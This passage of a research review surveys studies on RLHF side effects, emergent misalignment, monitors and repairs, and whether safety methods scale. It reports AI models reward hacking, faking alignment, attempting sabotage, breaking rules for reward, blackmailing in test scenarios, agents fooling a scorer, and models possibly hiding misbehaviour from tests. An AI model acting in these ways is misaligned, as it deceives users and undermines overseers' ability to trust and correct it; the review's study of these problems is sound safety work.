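Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method most people associate with making chatbots safe, trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured its effect on five kinds of behaviour. They used three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Llama-7B, all small and old by today's standards.

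Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers in a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. It was then trained further in two separate versions, PPO, where it learned to earn high scores from a second model that predicts human preferences, and DPO, where it learned directly from pairs of better and worse answers. The changes below are averages over the four models and both versions, relative to the original models.

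| Measure | Test | Change | Stage mainly responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence | No clear change | Imitation raised it slightly, then PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Stereotypical bias | Share of 1,152 biased statements the model agrees with | Up 150% | Imitation |
| Machine ethics | Share of 983 wrong acts the model fails to call wrong | Down 31% | Both |
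| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Down 25% | Imitation |
| Privacy | How often the model reveals details a user has asked it to keep secret | Leakage up 12% | PPO and DPO |

Li and colleagues suggest that the models became more biased because they had learned to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data can make a model more sycophantic.

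The same habit might explain the one improvement. In the ethics test, models had to say whether each act was against human morality, and the correct answer was always yes. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would look more ethical on this test and more biased on the other. Including some harmless acts would have shown whether the models could tell them apart from immoral ones. The truthfulness result has a different weakness, because scores on such benchmarks can also reflect general ability.

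Li and colleagues then tried to trace the changes to particular training examples. Their method estimates how a model's error on a test would change if one training example counted for slightly more. An exact calculation is impractical for models with billions of parameters, so they adapted an approximation called DataInf and used the appropriate measure of error for each stage of training. They scaled the results for each example by the largest one and averaged them:

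**contribution = −average of (influence of each example ÷ largest absolute influence)**

The contribution lies between −1 and 1. A high value means many examples pushed the model in the direction it moved, while a value near zero often means a few examples had most of the effect. Developers could use each example's score to find and remove harmful training data. However, Li and colleagues don't report retraining a model without those examples, so it is unclear how much this would help. For PPO, they had to analyse the model that predicts preferences instead of the chatbot.

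A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), still cites the study as evidence that preference training can worsen bias and privacy. The closest recent comparison, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), covers a different kind of training. It tested open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after they were trained to reason step by step. The training used worked examples, rewards for good reasoning, or distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one.

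| Measure | Before | Worked examples | Rewards | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity, ordinary instructions | 18% | 42% | 31% | 20% |
| Stereotyping, ordinary instructions | 5% | 4% | 14% | 11% |
| Stereotyping, instructions that encourage bias in general | 2% | 7% | 11% | 9% |
| Accuracy on ethics questions | 59% | 26% | 53% | 52% |

Bias rose in most of these comparisons, as it had under RLHF, but accuracy on ethics fell. The results support the general warning that training for one purpose can damage other behaviour, but they don't confirm the size, or even the direction, of each change that Li and colleagues found.

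### How the table can mislead

A result from one model may not hold for another. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, added examples to DPO training that rewarded a model for withholding private identifiers. In a model with 270 million parameters, accuracy on a harmlessness test fell steadily as they added examples, from 46.1% to 42.7%. In a model with two billion parameters, it fell slightly and then rose to 48.9% with the most examples, though results varied widely between runs. The small model's results alone would suggest that privacy training makes models less harmless, but its drop amounts to only about five of the 150 test items. Every score is also below the 50% expected from guessing, and the two models differ in ways other than size.

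Weak attacks make defences look better than they are. Waheed and colleagues ran two versions of a membership attack on the same deliberately overfitted model. One was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the other 61%. Staff who had only the weaker version would record that the model leaks nothing. Differential privacy can cause a similar mistake about evasion, because it can make the signals that many attacks follow useless. The model then seems robust until someone tries an attack that doesn't need those signals.

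Averages can hide effects that point in opposite directions. In the reasoning study, training on worked examples reduced leaks of personal data from 97% to 88% when the prompt contained examples of disclosure. But when the prompt showed the model how to refuse, leaks rose from 22% to 83%. An average over the two would hide that the model had largely stopped following privacy instructions. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' membership attack became much weaker overall, but not for every type of training example.

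A summary can also combine bad results from different models. A chart by Kini and colleagues shows all six of their measures getting worse after reasoning training, but the toxicity result comes from training on worked examples, the stereotyping result from training with rewards, and the safety result from distillation. Distillation reduced privacy leaks in every condition they tested, but the chart does not show this. The director should therefore keep a separate row for each training method.

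Finally, some harms go untested. Kini and colleagues checked eight technical reports or groups of reports on AI models, including those for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. They counted five with safety tests, mainly of whether a model refuses harmful requests, three with bias tests, and none with privacy or toxicity tests. Standard tests can also miss emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task starts to behave badly in general.

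For the director, the largest gap in this evidence is about loss of control. Nearly all the results above concern harms from existing systems, and none measures whether a defence makes an AI agent more or less likely to evade its operators. She can use them to see where her privacy, fairness and security teams might undo each other's work, but she can't infer from them whether any of that work reduces or increases the long-term risks.

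## Finding causes that several harms share

Suppose the director's reliability team finds that a coding model has learned to cheat on its tests. If the same flaw also makes the model deceive users or evade its operators, fixing it could help with several of her ten harm categories. But people often run together three claims that she needs to keep apart:

- A fault spreads: training that causes one kind of bad behaviour also causes others.
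- A detector carries over: a monitor built to catch one harm also catches another.
- A repair carries over: a measure that fixes one harm also reduces another.

There is good evidence that faults can spread. It is weaker for repairs, and the best test of detectors mostly counts against the claim.

### How a narrow fault spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in a 2025 paper of that name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and then asked it about other subjects. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. None of this was in the training data, and a copy trained on secure code did not behave this way.

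A second AI model measured the effect by rating each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. On the eight questions that became the standard test, about 20% of answers were misaligned. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team had picked those eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

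Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code. Reward hacking is a more realistic starting point, because it can arise in ordinary training. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training. As they expected, it learned to cheat, but it also began to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent.

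The researchers also tried several remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on the wider misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Prevent the model from cheating during training | Reduced it |
| Use more varied situations in safety training | Reduced it |
| Tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable (inoculation prompting) | Reduced it, even though the model still learned to cheat |
| Apply ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts | Hid it: the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agent tasks |

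Inoculation prompting gives a model permission to cheat during training, on the theory that it will then be less likely to learn to break rules in general. However, this may hide some of the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment on a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, in which inoculation cut misalignment from about 20% to 3%, but suitably chosen prompts brought much of it back.

Researchers still disagree about why such faults spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of explanation. The first is that narrow training strengthens a "bad character" the model had already learned from human writing. The second is that the spread comes from the intentions the training examples imply, and the third is that it comes from the training process itself.

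In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a more direct cause in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. Narrow training shifted the activations for unrelated prompts in much the same direction as for the training prompts. The shifts were more similar when the two sets of prompts had overlapped more inside the model before training, at least when the team measured the shifts at the last word or word fragment. This fits the idea that a model reuses one internal mechanism for many subjects, but a correlation can't prove it.

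### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, discrimination and power-seeking. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

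For each model, they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code:

**misalignment effect = average alignment score after secure code − average score after insecure code**

This comparison leaves out damage that any extra training might do. On a ten-point scale, the effect for DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, was 3.1 points in one training run and 4.4 in another. GPT-4o also became misaligned. But only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a statistically significant effect in both runs. Three others showed it in one run, and seven in neither.

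The effect also tended to appear late, after the model had learned most of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the model during training and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. The table covers all seven runs in which the effect appeared.

| Model and run | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the coding task learned by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
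| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped training early and kept at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI did not give outside users access to copies of GPT-4o saved during training, so the researchers lowered the learning rate instead. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. Lowering it removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

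Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long, but their medical experiment is evidence against this. All 12 models they trained to give reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. Stopping early never both prevented misalignment and preserved 90% of the skill. The test included questions about safety and harm, so part of the measured misalignment was probably the recklessness the models were trained to show.

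Zhang and colleagues' results are also less encouraging. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as training loss fell, that is, as the model fitted its training examples better. They tried several learning-rate schedules on a model learning risky financial advice, and none gave clearly better alignment at the same or lower loss. The two findings can both be true, because a model may pass a test of its new skill well before its training loss stops falling. But they suggest that how well early stopping works depends on the task.

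An early-stopped model can still have a hidden fault. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved more like the fully trained, misaligned version, though the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the version trained on secure code.

### Which harms get worse together

The director can't tell from a single misalignment rate which of her categories a fault affects. Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, and applied it to eight open models and 13 harmful training datasets. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will naturally give more of it.

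Some behaviours were already common before training and had less room to increase, so they measured each change as a share of the room left:

**shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)**

If a model deceives in 60% of test answers before training and 80% afterwards, the shift is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. The table gives average shifts over the 13 datasets for three of the models.

| Behaviour | Ministral-3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B |
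| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Discrimination | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Dangerous content | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Sycophancy | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In Ministral, almost every behaviour in the table got worse together. The model also lost almost seven percentage points of general ability, which may account for some of the change. In Gemma-4-31B, deception rose sharply while the other behaviours hardly changed. The assumption that all misbehaviour has one cause is therefore roughly right for Ministral but wrong for Gemma-4-31B.

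The standard eight questions can miss this. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero on the standard questions but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A security flaw in the training data can therefore cause a problem for fairness researchers that the standard questions don't detect.

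EMERGE also found no clear link between a model's size and how badly it was affected, while Schreiber and Goldstein found larger models more vulnerable. The studies conflict less than they seem to. EMERGE's largest model has 70 billion parameters, so the study doesn't cover models above 200 billion. Most of its 13 datasets also contain something other than insecure code, and some of them, such as bad advice, may affect small models more easily. But each EMERGE result comes from a single training run, which is a weakness given how much Schreiber and Goldstein's results varied between runs.

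### Whether one detector can cover two harms

If several harms left the same trace inside a model, one monitor might catch them all. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested this for harmful content and unsafe tool use by AI agents. Harmful content, such as instructions for arming a drone, is visible in the words themselves, but whether tool use is unsafe depends on the situation. If a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it, the payment can be unauthorised even if it names the right company and amount.

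Jiao and Anderson first tested three guard models, separate models that label content safe or unsafe. They used matched pairs of one safe and one unsafe example that isolated each kind of harm. The guards gave the unsafe example the higher risk score in more than 70% of pairs for harmful content, but did no better than chance for unsafe tool use.

The guards' internal activations still contained the information. A simple readout, which adds up a model's activations with fixed weights, ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly. The two harms had almost unrelated activation patterns, and a readout for one harm was less accurate on the other.

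They then ran a stricter test within a single dataset and measured the results by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. With ten unsafe and ten safe cases, there are 100 possible pairs, and a detector that ranks 76 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.76. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A detector that scores below 0.5 tends to rank safe cases as more dangerous than unsafe ones.

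Jiao and Anderson removed the shared component, the pattern that separates all unsafe cases from safe ones, and then fitted a new readout for each harm to what was left. Each readout had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on its own harm, but only 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

The test shows that each harm has a signal of its own, which a detector for the other would miss. The last figures don't show that a working tool-use monitor would mistake harmful content for safe content, because a real monitor could still use the shared component. Removing that component may itself have pushed the scores below 0.5. If it is the average difference between unsafe and safe cases, removing it makes the average differences for the two harms cancel out, which puts the two harms on opposite sides of the safe cases.

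A single detector can still handle both harms if it is trained on both. Jiao and Anderson trained one on six benchmarks and scored it by macro-F1, which balances missed harms against false alarms and gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight. The simplest version averaged 80.7 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best guard model. It used mostly different activations for each harm, so it was in effect two detectors with a shared score.

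The detector performed worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. Its best version averaged 86.2 on the six benchmarks, but only 65.7 when each was left out of training in turn and used as the test, compared with 61.1 for the best guard. A privacy team and a loss-of-control team could therefore share the software and the engineers who maintain it, but each would probably need its own examples of what to detect.

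### Whether a repair carries over

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested a repair that changes a model's activations while it answers. They collected honest and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B in 50 scenarios, such as one where an agent has to admit it missed a security flaw. From these answers they calculated an "honesty direction" (the pattern of activation that best separates the two kinds of answer) and a boundary between the two kinds.

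As the model writes, its activations for each token (a word or part of a word) have a position along this direction. If the position is on the dishonest side of the boundary, the first method moves it to a fixed target:

**new activations = old activations + (target − current position) × honesty direction**

The second method, mirroring, moves each token on the dishonest side by an amount that depends on how far it is on that side. Neither method changes tokens on the honest side.

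Herbster and colleagues tested whether this would help with a broader problem. They made the model misaligned by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice, then applied the honesty direction they had taken from the original model.

| Measure | Original model | After risky financial advice | With fixed target | With mirroring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
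| Average alignment score, out of 100 | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
| Honesty under pressure to lie | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest than it had been originally, but removed only 41% to 49% of the misaligned answers. The average alignment score recovered less than a third of what it had lost. Fixing the dishonesty therefore only partly fixed the other misbehaviour, and someone who tested honesty alone would have thought the model was completely fixed.

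Both methods of repair also lowered the original model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The fixed-target method lowered it from 82% to 66%, because it altered harmless answers too, while mirroring lowered it only to 79%.

The same honesty direction also worked in other settings, including Among Us, a game in which two impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's share of wins from 49% to 95% with the fixed target and to 80% with mirroring. Herbster and colleagues credit the increase to honesty because they say steering doesn't make the impostors worse players. That is doubtful for the fixed target, given its MMLU result, so 80% is probably the safer figure. The game shows that a repair for dishonesty can work in a new setting, but it doesn't show that the repair works on another kind of harm.

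Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tried to prevent misbehaviour during training instead. He gave a model with four billion parameters tasks in which breaking a stated rule earned a higher reward. For example, an agent might have an allowance of ten calls to a paid service but get more work done by making 17. One version of the model learned from the task reward alone. The other also lost a point whenever it broke a rule:

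**reward = task reward − 1 if the agent broke any rule**

If the best honest strategy scores 0.7, and the best cheating strategy would have scored 1.0 but now scores 0, the honest strategy scores higher. The model still has to learn this by trial and error.

Shen tested whether the penalty's effect would transfer to a different kind of task. He trained both versions only on software repair, where an agent can cheat by submitting misleading test reports, and then tested them on dividing up limited resources. The version trained on task reward alone broke the rules for profit in 45.2% of runs, compared with 27.4% for the version with the penalty.

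That is 28 of 62 runs against 17 of 62. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 1 to 34 percentage points, so the true effect could be small. We also can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference arose because the penalty taught restraint and how much because the other version learned to cheat.

The results of Shen's other transfer tests varied widely. On tasks where the rules about evidence changed halfway through, a penalty learned on resource tasks raised the share completed without violations from 53% to 89%. When permissions also changed, the gain was only 11 percentage points.

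All of these tests concern one broad kind of misbehaviour, exceeding stated limits to get a better result. That is close to what the Hugging Face agents did, so the work is relevant to both reliability and loss of control. The director can't tell from these tests whether the penalty would also reduce bias or privacy leaks, or whether any of these repairs would work on much stronger systems.

### Why a fault can spread further than its repair

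Even if one bad lesson can corrupt a model in general, one good lesson may not fix it in general. Suppose good behaviour on privacy needs both a shared component (perhaps a general tendency to avoid harm) and a component of its own, and the same is true of fairness. Breaking the shared component damages both, and repairing it helps both. But if only the component specific to privacy is broken, repairing it won't improve fairness.

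| Problem | Repair | Privacy afterwards | Fairness afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared component broken | Restore it | Good | Good |
| Shared component broken | Add a filter that blocks leaks | Good | Bad |
| Shared component and fairness component both broken | Restore the shared one | Good | Bad |
| Only the fairness component broken | Strengthen the shared one | Good | Bad |

Experiments on emergent misalignment usually resemble the first two rows, because researchers start with a well-behaved model and then damage it. Many problems in existing systems are more like the last row. When a model treats a minority badly because it was trained on too few examples, or leaks a record it has memorised, nobody has damaged a component that these harms share, so there may be none to restore.

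It is also harder to show that a repair has spread than that a fault has. A few hundred bad answers on unrelated subjects can show that a fault has spread, but to show the same for a repair, researchers have to find good behaviour wherever the fault might reappear. Anthropic's chat-style safety training, for example, would have looked successful in tests that used only chats, even though bad behaviour remained in other settings.

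Repairs can also come too late to work fully. In one of Shen's experiments, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, but by the end of training the model broke the rules for profit in 98% of restricted test runs. Adding the penalty after a model had learned to cheat only partly reduced the violations.

Prevention is probably the best candidate for shared work. If the reliability team stops training from rewarding models for cheating, it may also prevent some deception and sabotage, and the director can reasonably count part of that work towards loss of control. If the team instead repairs a model after training, she should ask it to leave one harm out of the repair and measure that harm before and after, both in chats and in agent tasks. Even a good result wouldn't give her a spillover rate directly, because a repair that halves the misaligned answers for another harm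 might save the team working on that harm years of work, or only the easier half of its job.

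## Judging whether methods for current systems will work on stronger ones

The director's teams can test their methods only on current models, but long-term risks come from models that don't exist yet. She can count near-term work towards a long-term risk only if stronger systems still have the problem and the method still works on them. If the problem disappears as models improve, the work has no long-term value. If the problem remains but the method fails, the work may do harm, because people will trust a safeguard that no longer protects them.

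### Problems that appear early

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues made the best-known case for starting with current systems. They thought arguing about superintelligent machines led to vague speculation, so they picked five problems that they expected to matter more as AI became more capable and that researchers could already experiment on. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

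| Problem | What the robot might do |
| --- | --- |
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Oversight too costly to repeat often | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Unsafe exploration | Try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Use its office habits on a factory floor |

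Reward hacking was a good choice of problem to study. Ten years later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is much the same trick as the robot's. But this only shows that the problem carried over to stronger systems. A decade of research on reward hacking didn't prevent the attack, so the example is weak evidence that early solutions last.

Amodei and colleagues gave one reason why solutions might still work on later systems. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture. If a system learned to avoid side effects separately from learning its main task, developers might be able to reuse that part in the next system.

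Work on real systems also gives feedback that theory lacks. Anthropic's researchers found that telling a model it may cheat makes it behave better elsewhere, which few people would have predicted from first principles. An experimenter may discover in an afternoon a wrong assumption that a theorist could hold for years.

### Why a success can mislead

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 research directions that might help prevent human extinction. They accepted that solutions to present problems, such as accidents with self-driving cars, could help later if they generalise to more powerful systems, but warned that techniques that don't generalise could create "a false sense of security". They treated working out which techniques will generalise as a separate research problem.

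In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued that many of the problems of superhuman AI won't appear in systems weak enough to be safe. Researchers would first face these problems in a system that could kill everyone, so they would have no second attempt if they failed.

One reason methods for current systems might fail on stronger ones is that stronger models might hide their misbehaviour. A weak model's misbehaviour is usually easy to see, but a stronger model might recognise a test, work out what its developers want to see, and behave well until the test ends. Training it against the misbehaviour that developers can see might even teach it to hide the rest.

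How much should a successful test reassure the director? Suppose she gives a method a 50% chance of working on much stronger systems, and assumes that any method that works there would also pass a test on today's models. Then:

**chance it works, after a pass = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × pass rate of methods that will later fail)**

If 30% of the methods that will later fail can pass today's test, a pass raises a researcher's estimate that a method will work on stronger systems from 50% to 77%. If 90% of them can pass, the estimate rises only to 53%, and the test is hardly worth running to predict later success. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the experimenters is probably about this pass rate, which nobody has measured.

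One method has already become less effective between model generations. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor.

Work aimed directly at the long-term risk may also fail when it is needed, because nobody can test a theory about superhuman systems on a superhuman system. So none of this shows that the director should prefer theory.

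### What happened to RLHF

RLHF moved from long-term safety research into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped it. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, he later called it a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

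OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT. The director sees this as spillover from long-term to near-term work, since the method helped companies make chatbots more useful and less likely to say offensive things, even though it can worsen other harms. But RLHF may also have brought more powerful AI closer.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by his decision to work on RLHF. He thought it was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked almost as well. He expected it to become more important, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. He also expected safety researchers to contribute little to capabilities in general, since they are few and aren't trying to speed up capabilities progress. Yet he didn't regard all work on RLHF as good for safety, and he warned against treating progress on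 RLHF as progress on alignment.

A critic replied in the post's comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic guessed that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

The two sides then estimated the damage. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. A defender of RLHF thought that might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and put the overall effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic thought this money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly to that goal. Multiplying the defender's one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten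 weeks. These are guesses about ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share depends on how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF.

The evidence on that share is mixed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF, but it may also have changed other things between the two, including the training data. The defender recalled comparisons on similar tasks that showed a real but modest improvement. The critic cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot, as a product made without RLHF, but relied on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

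Christiano's point that others would have developed RLHF anyway applies to the benefits as well as the harm. If another team would have produced it a year later, he deserves credit for one year of safer chatbots and one year of early work on harder problems, and blame for whatever his work accelerated in that year. Inevitable research can still do good or harm, because doing something sooner can matter a great deal, as a reply pointed out to a commenter who had concluded that such research must be neutral.

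RLHF's long-term value is limited by how well people can judge a model's answers. They can usually tell whether a chatbot was rude, but they may miss a subtle flaw in a thousand pages of code. As models take on work that people can't check, RLHF will reward whatever looks good to the people judging it. Its spillover to existing products was large, but its direct contribution to controlling much stronger systems is probably smaller and harder to establish.

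### Testing whether safety scores follow capability

Some safety problems may shrink without any safety research, simply because models get better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for these by comparing safety scores with general ability. Their main analysis used 26 chat models, all old by today's standards. They:

1. collected each model's scores on 12 tests of capability, such as mathematics and medical questions;
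2. combined these into one capability score, giving more weight to tests that separated the models well (a technique called principal component analysis, which here captured about 71% of the variation);
3. arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer;
4. ranked the models by capability and by safety, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

A correlation of 100% means that models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and −100% means that the order is reversed. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

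| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Equal treatment in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
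| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

(Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.)

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied correlated highly with capability. A company can raise its score on one of these by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing.

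It can happen because of a small choice in how to measure something. A well-calibrated model knows how likely it is to be right. One common measure of this, the Brier score, has two parts:

**Brier score = calibration error + p × (1 − p)**

Here p is the model's chance of being right, the calibration error is squared, and a lower total is better. Suppose one model is 95% confident in every answer and right 95% of the time, while another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.0475 and the second 0.24. In the study, models' rankings on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that keeps only the calibration error.

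Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave the problems that scale will solve and work on those that will persist or get worse. That is reasonable advice for someone who cares only about future systems. But a near-term team also has reason to work on a shrinking problem, because it hurts people in the meantime.

A high correlation with capability can also mean that the benchmark doesn't measure the problem. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, which a capable model can do without any tendency to behave well. In MACHIAVELLI, which measures what models do in text adventures, more capable models tended to behave worse.

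A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of their study, raised a more basic objection. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have given them more safety training. That training could explain the correlation, in which case the problem would return if developers stopped it. The commenter added that someone could change the result by choosing different models. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show causation and depend on which models are sampled, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding the problems that will persist.

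### What later comparisons found

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The general pattern held for models from before and after October 2024.

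One example is BBQ, a popular bias test. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also be bad at reasoning. Models' rankings on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. In recent commercial releases, developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

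*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two tests of knowledge with how they behaved as agents. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, more knowledgeable ones completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmailing people or leaking information in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40 models, though the data couldn't establish whether the change was real. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models and almost none among 18. This is a reason to be wary of any trend that rests on a few models.

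The relationship between sycophancy and model capability can change quickly. *Safetywashing* suggested that sycophancy might start to improve with capability, as truthfulness had. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, the larger Pro model in generation 2.5 was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash (1.94 against 1.71, where higher is worse). In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash (1.46 against 1.53). But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites an experiment in which sycophancy about images was 72.4% in a model with 7 billion parameters and 95.3% in a related model with 72 billion. The paper concludes from the wider literature that some safety properties worsen with scale, some improve, and many show no clear trend.

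A rising safety score can also come from something other than greater caution. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested models that write plans for robots. The share of plans that were safe closely followed a simple product:

**safe plans ≈ workable plans × safety awareness**

A model's share of safe plans can rise without any improvement in its safety awareness. If awareness stays at 50% while the share of workable plans rises from 40% to 90%, the share of safe plans rises from 20% to 45%. Among the 18 open models in the study, safety awareness improved with size only about a sixth as fast as planning ability.

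*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a more encouraging trend. Across 72 models, newer ones committed fewer safety violations (a correlation of −0.61 with release date), and larger open models also tended to do better. But Llama models still had high violation rates at 70 billion parameters, which suggests that the developer's training matters more than size. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability but 0.09 points lower for avoiding harm.

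All these studies compare finished models. They can suggest which problems will remain, but researchers can only find out whether a particular defence works on stronger models by applying it to both weaker and stronger ones.

### How much academic work already helps

If ordinary research on current systems carries over, long-term safety is less neglected than the number of dedicated researchers suggests. Gavin Leech made this argument in 2020 in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Academic AI is enormous, he reasoned, so even a small overlap could equal the work of the dedicated field. He estimated the overlap as

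**relevant share = C × CS × SL + S × SL**

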